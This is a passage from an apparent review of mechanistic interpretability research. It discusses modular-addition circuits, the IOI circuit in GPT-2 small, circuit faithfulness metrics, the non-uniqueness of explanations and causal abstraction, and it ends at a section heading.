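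However, comparing the two formulas with a network's scores can identify the wrong mechanism. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes networks with constant attention that used the pizza algorithm. The clock formula still fitted their complete output scores better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula. This happens because most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which adds a small contribution that favours the right answer precisely when the pizza factor is close to zero. The scores therefore resemble a clock's, even though the networks mostly use the pizza algorithm. Isolating a single circle, as Zhong and colleagues did, removes this contribution.

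Variance explained does not separate the clock and pizza formulas well. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores from each formula and found that either formula's components could explain 81 per cent of the variance in the other's scores. It therefore also measured how much the pizza components added to the fraction of variance explained once the clock components were included. They added 0.19 for artificial pizza scores, but at most 0.0012 for the networks in that study.

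### A shared algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that networks of both kinds follow one more general method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders, each of which narrows down the possibilities. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

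The theorem doesn't apply directly to 113, which is prime and so doesn't split into smaller factors. But each frequency can still narrow the answer down to a group of candidates that sit close together on its circle. For 50 + 80, the five highest-scoring candidates are 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 at frequency 14, and 17, 46, 59, 88 and 101 at frequency 35. Only 17 is in both groups.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their formula implies that, for a modulus of 113, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the right answer a lead of at least 0.4. They found the predicted logarithmic growth in clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs. In MLPs of up to four layers, they could also replace the input to every neuron with fitted sine waves and keep perfect accuracy. Later layers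 of deeper transformers needed a more complicated formula.

The shared method describes both clock and pizza but leaves out the steps that distinguish them, roughly as "sort the list by comparing pairs" describes both bubble sort and bitonic sort. It explains why several frequencies work better than one and what will happen if a frequency disappears, but not why a damaged pizza network fails on opposite pairs. Two descriptions of the same network can therefore both be accurate without either replacing the other.

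Whether two networks use the same algorithm also depends on the level of description. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built networks that use six different methods to check whether a list is a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 10. On their measure of shared interpretation, which goes up to 1, the four sorting methods scored 0.43 with one another on average, but only 0.01 with the two counting methods.

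A second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), questions the lower-level distinction itself. The researchers examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at each group's values before the ReLU. In both networks these values formed the flat disc that the pizza algorithm predicts, with two directions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed much the same pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

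This finding leaves the formula for the output scores unchallenged, but it does challenge the second step of the original account, in which attention helps to multiply the cosines and sines. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring in different places, because Nanda and colleagues fitted their formula to the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU. A shared disc also doesn't account for the different output patterns that Zhong and colleagues found. I think the clock formula is well supported as an account of the scores, but how networks with ordinary attention compute them is still disputed.

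### What the neurons add up to

No single neuron computes the clean cosine in the formula. Each one receives a wave with its own shift, the ReLU cuts off the negative part, and the output weights add the results together. Yip and colleagues compare this to estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each neuron. With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, the sum would become an integral:

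∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here φ is the shift, which runs through a full circle, and k includes the factor 2π/p. A real network has a finite number of neurons with slightly uneven shifts, so the sum over its neurons differs from the integral. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the average error was 3 to 5 per cent. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks whose weights follow cosine waves with random shifts. The probability that such a network gives the right answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

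He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe the process as a majority vote in which the errors of individual neurons cancel out. The vote produces an imperfect signal for the right answer, which they call a "flawed indicator function". The flaw is easiest to see if each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU, a simplification they use for their theory. The total then has smaller peaks at twice each input. For 50 + 80, with every frequency equally represented, the highest peak is at 17, and there are peaks about half as high at 100 and 47. The answer is still correct, but a description that mentioned only the peak at 17 would omit the two smaller peaks that the network also produces.

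### Scoring an explanation by the proof it permits

The cosine formula explains 95 per cent of the variance, but that figure doesn't show whether the other 5 per cent could ever change an answer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test, in which a researcher uses the explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some number. The explanation scores well if the proof takes little computation to check and the guaranteed accuracy is close to the real one.

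Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works, but the proof is extremely long. One can prove almost immediately that accuracy is at least zero, but that bound is uninformative. An explanation is valuable if it allows a proof that is both short and informative.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copy the number that gets the most.

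| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's pathways separately | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how attention grows | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker.

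The guarantee drops because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.2, and three unexplained parts of the network can each shift the scores by up to 0.5. Their effects may nearly cancel in practice, but unless the researcher can show why, the proof has to allow for a shift of 1.5, which would change the answer. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention weights, where one simple pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next. When the researchers simplified each matrix that produces this pattern separately and assumed the worst about how the small errors would combine, the guarantee became worthless.

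A weak guarantee therefore doesn't show that an explanation is false. These networks are actually 99.9 per cent accurate, so the gap between that and the guaranteed 70.2 per cent reflects what the researchers could not account for with a short proof. There is some evidence that the score tracks faithfulness. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be tighter for networks whose attention weights were closer to the simple pattern.

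Yip and colleagues applied the idea to the MLP in modular addition. They used the rectangle account to prove, without running every pair of inputs, that the error was at most 48 to 70 per cent of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency. The measured error was 3 to 5 per cent. They attribute the gap to knowing no efficient way to calculate how errors from neighbouring rectangles cancel. So their account explains what the MLP approximates, but not why the approximation is so close.

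*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it. Researchers may simplify as much as they like, but they have to put a limit on the error each simplification introduces, much as physicists do when they check the ideal gas law against the virial equation. This is stricter than Strevens's requirement that a distortion be harmless, because researchers also have to prove that it is.

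### A description or an idealisation?

The statement "The network's answers depend on these five frequencies" is true, but it is an abstraction because it leaves out how the neurons combine them. The formula is an idealisation because it contains perfect cosines where the network has approximate ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about the mathematics behind the formula, which a network "need not implement" literally.

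The formula is an unusually well-tested idealisation. It correctly identifies the difference-makers behind an answer such as 17, which the researchers checked by deleting what it leaves out. But it doesn't explain how the network multiplies, and the original account of that step may be wrong. The formula therefore meets the strict standard for the final scores but not for the middle of the network.

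Few of the conditions that made this possible hold for large models. Researchers could check all 12,769 inputs, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten words. Mathematicians already knew that waves are a natural way to describe modular addition, so the researchers could recognise the pattern, but there is no comparable theory of how to continue a paragraph. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task.

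Even on this task, two networks may not learn the same algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, see a different use for simple cases that researchers can solve completely. They compare these cases to the hydrogen atom, which gives physicists intuitions about more complicated systems. Modular addition has given researchers similar intuitions about methods. It showed, for example, that the formula describing a network's main mechanism can fit the network's outputs less well than another formula does. What the main mechanism leaves unexplained may be harder to deal with in larger networks. Gross and colleagues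 suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, researchers could understand a large model's main mechanism correctly and still be unable to prove much about its behaviour.

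## The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Unlike the networks in the modular addition studies, which had only one task to learn, OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small can continue almost any English text. Nobody has a complete account of how it does so. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain one narrow ability, finishing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

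The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 gives every possible next word a score called a logit. They measured the logit difference, the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated one, and it averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The correct name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

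### The groups of attention heads

At each word, an attention head gives that word and each earlier one an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to mix information from those words and adds the result to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. While the network processed the original sentence, they replaced one head's output along a single route with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names, and kept the other heads at their original values. If the logit difference fell sharply, that route mattered. They ended up with a circuit of 26 heads, which they interpret as finding the names, discarding the repeated one, and outputting the one that is left.

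| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it was |
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", copy information about the "John" just before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that copy to locate the first one, which gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", pick up that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
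| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Normally contribute little, but copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The labels are based on separate experiments. For example, Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Wang and colleagues don't know why the negative heads exist, but suggest that these heads stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

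Other experiments show that "discard the repeated name" simplifies what the S-inhibition heads do. Changing the name information in these heads' outputs while keeping the position information lowered the logit difference only from 3.55 to 2.45. Keeping the name information and reversing the positions lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The heads therefore mostly signal where the repeated name was, and to a lesser extent which name it was.

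The account also covers only attention heads. The MLPs kept running in all of these experiments, and GPT-2 can't do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer switched off. The 26 heads therefore perform the task only with the MLPs' help, and Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role for later work.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 with every head outside it ablated. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This removes information about who is who but keeps the grammar. Let F(X) be the average logit difference when only the heads in X work normally, M the whole network and C the circuit. They defined three criteria:

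- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: the circuit and the network stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
- Minimality: every head in the circuit matters, at least once some set of other heads is gone.

The circuit scored 3.10, or 87 per cent of the network's 3.56. This test measures behavioural faithfulness, because it compares only outputs. The score would be the same if the researchers had mislabelled every head, since the test does not use the labels.

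It also doesn't distinguish a fuller account from a poorer one. For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. It came within 0.1 of the network, closer than the full circuit did, but it did badly on completeness. When they removed random sets of heads, or a whole group such as the name movers, the network's performance held up much better than the naive circuit's.

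The full circuit stayed close to the network in those tests, and every head in it met the minimality criterion, some by as little as 1 per cent of the original logit difference. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, they found some for which the circuit and the network differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The full circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the completeness test, which comes closer than the faithfulness test to measuring mechanistic faithfulness.

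The account did lead to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the added sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent, so the increase was not caused just by adding a sentence. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit.

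### How the ablation changes the score

The figure of 87 per cent is the circuit's result divided by the network's. Many researchers also subtract a baseline, as Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, do:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, such as the logit difference, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that does no better than the ablated network scores 0, and one that does as well as the whole network scores 1.

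Suppose a network's logit difference is n × g + r. The heads in the circuit supply n, their evidence for "Mary" over "John", which is 3. Parts outside the circuit supply g, which is 1 whenever the sentence calls for a name, and r, which adds another 1 in favour of "Mary". The whole network therefore scores 4. The circuit's score depends on what replaces the ablated values:

| Replacement value | Circuit | Everything ablated | Faithfulness |
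|---|---|---|---|
| Average over similar sentences (mean ablation) | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Value from one other sentence (resample ablation) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.67 |
| Zero (zero ablation) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mean ablation brings r to 0 but leaves g at 1, because all the similar sentences call for a name. In the sentence chosen for resampling, r happens to be −0.5. Zero ablation sets both g and r to 0, which removes the circuit's contribution.

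Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that real scores are just as sensitive. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had used the same method. On the IOI circuit, ablating single connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, and resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating connections at specific word positions, the version closest to Wang and colleagues' own hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100 per cent. The circuit usually gave the correct name a larger lead over the other name than GPT-2 itself does, so it probably leaves out parts that reduce that lead.

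The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose a circuit's logit differences on two sentences are 3 and 2, and the network's are 4 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 100 per cent, but averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit with the second calculation. The circuit matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual sentences. Scores for single sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the network's logit difference is close to zero.

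To see whether there is a single right way to ablate, Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of x's so far in a list. One of its connections carries only the positions of the items. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Resample ablation leaves it intact, because positions are the same in every list, so the circuit doesn't need the connection. Both circuits are correct, for slightly different tasks. Miller and colleagues also found that three automatic methods for finding circuits all recovered the circuit perfectly when the answer they were compared to assumed the same ablation the methods used. Earlier researchers had thought that all three made mistakes on this transformer, because they had compared circuits found with resample ablation to an answer that assumed zero ablation.

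They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever GPT-2 uses to predict that a name comes next, while mean ablation is better if the question is only how it chooses between the names.

### Stricter tests and smaller circuits

A score of 87 per cent is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore designed statistical tests, three of which describe an ideal circuit:

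- Equivalence: the circuit and the network each outscore the other about half the time.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the performance of the whole network.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters more than connections added at random.

Two circuits that programmers had compiled into small transformers passed all three tests. The IOI circuit failed all three, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of its connections with little effect on its faithfulness. But the circuit was still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the network's connections, so Wang and colleagues had clearly found something real.

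Failing the equivalence test is less serious than it sounds. A circuit that scored 3.1 on every sentence where the network scored 3.56 would fail, even if it always chose the right name. Whether the difference matters depends on how precise the answer needs to be, as with the ideal gas law.

Marks and colleagues faced a different problem, because their circuits had to be small enough for people to read. They built them from sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. One circuit explains how the model makes a verb agree with its subject when another clause comes between them, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does" and not "do". They included only parts with a fairly large effect, which left 86 nodes, some of them features and some the autoencoders' errors. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21.

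They interpret this circuit as two pathways, one that detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs, and another that carries that information to the end of the clause between subject and verb. These parts alone recover only about a fifth of the model's preference for the correct verb. The parts may still be difference-makers, because removing just a few nodes from circuits of this kind was enough to eliminate the model's ability to do the task. A faithfulness score measures only whether parts are sufficient for a behaviour, and they can be necessary without being sufficient.

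Marks and colleagues also showed that such circuits can be useful. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could tell the professions apart by gender alone. They then inspected the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to identifying the profession, and removed them. The classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent.

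### Backup pathways

Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, far less than we would expect if these heads copy "Mary" to the output. After the removal, the backup heads started to copy the name and the negative heads had a weaker effect. One negative head began to favour the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused this. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss.

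Compensation makes it harder to say which heads are difference-makers. The name movers matter a great deal when measured by path patching, which holds the other heads at their normal values, but they hardly matter when the other heads can change in response. The first result concerns how GPT-2 normally produces "Mary", and the second concerns what would happen if an engineer deleted the name movers.

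A related problem arises when several pathways are active at once and each is sufficient to produce the answer, which philosophers call overdetermination. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network with two identical circuits that outputs the answer if either one finds it. Each circuit is perfectly faithful on its own, so a researcher who finds one may wrongly think the explanation is complete. Removing that circuit doesn't change the output, so another researcher may wrongly conclude that it is irrelevant. Only the completeness test reveals the second circuit, by removing the first from both the network and the proposed circuit and comparing the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a real case in Llama-2 7B, where several pathways write the answer at the same time when the model reasons step by step.

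*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes overdetermination from underspecification. In underspecification, there isn't enough data to choose between explanations, as when two sorting networks give the same outputs. Researchers can reduce it by allowing only certain kinds of explanation, such as simple ones. Overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions, because the competing pathways actually exist in the network.

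### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Testing every possible circuit is infeasible in GPT-2 but feasible in a very small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these, they listed every way of labelling its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations, finding about 536 per circuit on average and 45,543 in total.

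An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Its two hidden neurons are h1 = ReLU(A + B) and h2 = ReLU(A + B − 1), and its output is h1 − 2·h2.

| Inputs | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 1, one 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

It is natural to read h1 as "A or B" and h2 as "A and B". The output neuron could then be computing either "h1 but not h2" or "exactly one of h1 and h2". These readings disagree only when h1 is off and h2 is on, which no input produces. A researcher can force this state by setting h1 to 0 and h2 to 1. The output is then −2, which counts as 0, so "h1 but not h2" is the better reading.

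Interventions don't always show which algorithm a network uses. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose values matched each algorithm's intermediate steps, so that changing a value had the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

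The conflict is less serious than these totals suggest, because "this subnetwork can compute XOR on its own" can be true of all 85 subnetworks at once. The explanations conflict only if each researcher claims to have found the only way the network computes XOR. Méloux and colleagues show that researchers often write as if there were only one, with phrases such as "discover the circuit". They acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale has to show that it does.

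### Evidence from larger language models

Work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists in larger models but varies from case to case. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took small groups of neurons in language models from three families and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Zero ablation and resample ablation gave completely different results for the same neurons. The paper also cites an earlier finding that the same task can have structurally different circuits, all faithful and sparse. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proposes measuring how much two faithful circuits differ by the share of connections they have in common. This helps distinguish rival circuits, which share almost no connections, from circuits that differ by only one minor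 connection.

IOI may not be a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits separately on different variants of the same task and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on another. In all three models tested, there were pairs of IOI variants where each variant's circuit failed to explain the model's behaviour on the other variant. A circuit found on 15 templates may therefore describe how a model handles those templates rather than how it identifies indirect objects in general.

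A circuit's properties also depend on the size of its components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits in five language models. Circuits made of large components, such as whole MLPs, were similar from one example to the next, but removing the circuit for one task harmed performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the original task. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but changed from example to example.

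*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports more encouraging results for language models that grade text, using a measure from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a 2025 test suite. The researchers started with fully corrupted activations and restored the most important connections first. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the model's judgement. The circuits also stayed much the same when the researchers paraphrased the instructions, which is evidence that they don't depend on the exact wording. But like Wang and colleagues' 87 per cent, the recovered share measures sufficiency, so another set of connections might do equally well.

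### What this means for the two standards

The strict standard still works as a definition of a good explanation, because there is a fact about what each head and neuron does. If two pathways both produce the answer, a strictly faithful account describes both. But a high faithfulness score, the usual evidence that an explanation meets this standard, can't show that the explanation's steps are the network's steps, since thousands of incompatible explanations can score perfectly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ablating a circuit supports a claim about the effect of that ablation, but "not yet a unique localisation" of the behaviour. They recommend stating which explanations fit the evidence equally well, and claiming only what those explanations have in common.

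The question-relative standard works better when there are many explanations, as long as they give the same answer to the question being asked. The naive circuit and the full one both imply that GPT-2 relies on repetition to choose between two names, and the experiment with the extra sentence supports that answer. But the naive circuit gives the wrong answer about what happens when the name movers are removed, because it leaves out the backup heads.

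This standard also requires a more precise question than its defenders might expect. "How does GPT-2 do IOI?" is too vague, because the answer can change with the ablation, the sentence templates and whether other heads' outputs can change in response to the ablation. Researchers need to specify these conditions before they test a circuit, because choosing the ablation afterwards for its good score means choosing the question to suit the explanation.

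Some questions require nearly everything the strict standard does. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a model from copying names out of private documents. The engineer could start with a circuit that is sufficient for the copying, but would also have to find every other pathway that could take over once that circuit is removed.

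## Matching a network to a high-level algorithm

The researchers who found the IOI circuit started from GPT-2's parts and worked out what each part did. In causal abstraction, a researcher first writes down a simple algorithm, then guesses where the network might hold each of its intermediate values and tests the guess by changing those values. Causal abstraction is the most developed formal account of when a simple algorithm is true of a complex network. Work on it has also shown how much such a claim depends on the mapping between the algorithm and the network.

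### Swapping an intermediate value

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. A person might first work out S = a + b and then add c, and the hypothesis is that the network does the same. Testing it requires three things:

- The high-level model is the algorithm, written as variables that affect one another. Here a and b determine S, and S and c determine the output.
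- The alignment map matches each variable to a part of the network and translates the activations there into values of the variable. It might match S to a group of neurons called L.
- An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the activations in one place with those that another input, the source, produces there.

Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, S changes from 3 to 9 while c stays at 3, so the output is 12. The researcher then copies the activations at L from the source run into the base run. If L holds a + b and the network uses it as the algorithm does, the network must also output 12. If L held only a, the output would be 9. If L held a + b + c, the output would be 15. If the network didn't use L at all, the output would stay at 6.

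One swap can't settle the matter. A location that held b + c would also give 12, because 1 + 11 = 12. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, a location holding a + b still gives 12, but one holding b + c gives 13. The algorithm matches the network exactly only if, for every base and source,

A(base, with S from source) = N(base, with L from source)

where A is the algorithm's output and N is the network's. With 1,000 possible inputs there are a million such pairs.

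This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because a probe can read S from activations that have no effect on the output. *Causal Abstraction* shows that every alignment breaks down into three operations: ignoring some of the network's variables, grouping others together, and treating different values as the same. All three only leave out detail, so an exact match is an abstraction in the strict sense, not an idealisation. The same framework covers LIME as an approximate match to a model with only an input and an output.

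### Neurons that hold a mixture

A network's neurons needn't correspond to the algorithm's variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. The network has two neurons, h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

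Suppose the alignment map matches h1 to p and h2 to q. The base has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source has p = 1 and q = 1. Taking p from the source should make the answer "true". But h1 is 0.60 in the source run and h2 is 0.94 in the base run, so the sum is only 1.54 and the network outputs "false". The two neurons hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the activations back, swaps the first value and then restores the rotation, the network passes every test, so the failure came from the map rather than the network.

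Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore let a computer learn the rotation. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. They applied it to a small network trained on hierarchical equality, a task in which the network sees two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They found a rotation under which the output of every swap agreed with an algorithm that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results.

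They also got a perfect score when they matched an algorithm to a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another. The algorithm had a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the activations matched to that variable only encoded the identities of the two words. Swapping those activations between inputs transferred everything needed to work out the relation, even though the network had not yet worked it out at that point. An algorithm can therefore get a perfect score and still be wrong about what the network has computed so far.

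### What a score below 100 per cent means

Exact matches are rare in practice, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The score needs a baseline. In the addition example, a location with no effect on the output would score 6.7 per cent, because a + b is the same for the base and the source in that share of pairs. On a task with two equally common answers, such a location could score around 50 per cent.

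A score of 97 per cent means that the match holds in 97 per cent of swaps, not that the algorithm describes 97 per cent of the mechanism. The failures might be random, or they might occur every time a + b is 17 or 18 in the source, which is true of 3 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. In the second case, the explanation is right except about the largest sums, where it is always wrong. As with the ideal gas law, anyone relying on the approximation has to know where it fails.

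Intermediate scores can also show that no single algorithm fits. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested a GPT-2 small model trained to add three numbers against algorithms that first add two of them. These algorithms had intermediate scores from layer 5 to layer 11, which suggests that the network moves gradually from separate numbers to the total, without holding a partial sum at any one layer.

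A researcher could always improve the score by building the network's exceptions into the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a reason to keep the simpler version. Suppose a network for hierarchical equality treats one pair of different objects as if they matched, and then answers wrongly. An algorithm that included this exception would fit the network perfectly, but the error would then count as normal operation. With the simpler algorithm, a researcher can explain the wrong answer by saying that the network misrepresented the pair.

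### If the map may be any function

A rotation is a linear map, but the general definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such limit, a perfect match exists between a network and any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
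- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own share.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for modern networks, and prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights if one ignores rounding. Because the activations identify the input, the map can compute any intermediate value the algorithm needs. Because every output has some activations that produce it, the map can also translate a swapped value into activations that give the required answer.

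Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for which a map can do computation that the network is supposed to do. The circuit performs hierarchical equality with two internal values, d1 and d2. d1 is 1 if the first pair matches, and d2 is already the final answer, which the output copies. The circuit has no separate value for whether the second pair matches, but a map can create one, b2, by setting it to 1 whenever d1 and d2 are equal.

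Suppose the first pair in the base differs and the second pair matches, so d1 and d2 are both 0 and b2 is 1. The researcher swaps in d1 = 1 from a source whose first pair matches, and keeps b2 at 1. Translating back requires d1 and d2 to be equal, so d2 becomes 1 and the circuit outputs "yes", as the two-comparison algorithm predicts. But the map compared the two pairs, and the circuit only copied d2.

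Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a computer could learn such maps. They compared a map that used the neurons as they are, a linear map, and a non-linear map made from a reversible neural network. They trained the last two on some swaps and scored them on others.

For hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues used three-layer networks. With linear maps, the match to the two-comparison algorithm was much worse in the third layer, as earlier work had found. With non-linear maps it was close to perfect in every layer, so the difference between layers depended on the choice of map. In networks with random weights, the most complex maps still scored over 80 per cent. One algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small to learn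 it.

They also used the IOI task, with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights. The maps could also match it, though less accurately, to the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores both before training and throughout it.

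The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, but the experiments extend the result to networks that don't. A high score under a flexible enough map is not evidence that a network implements the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

### Constraining the map

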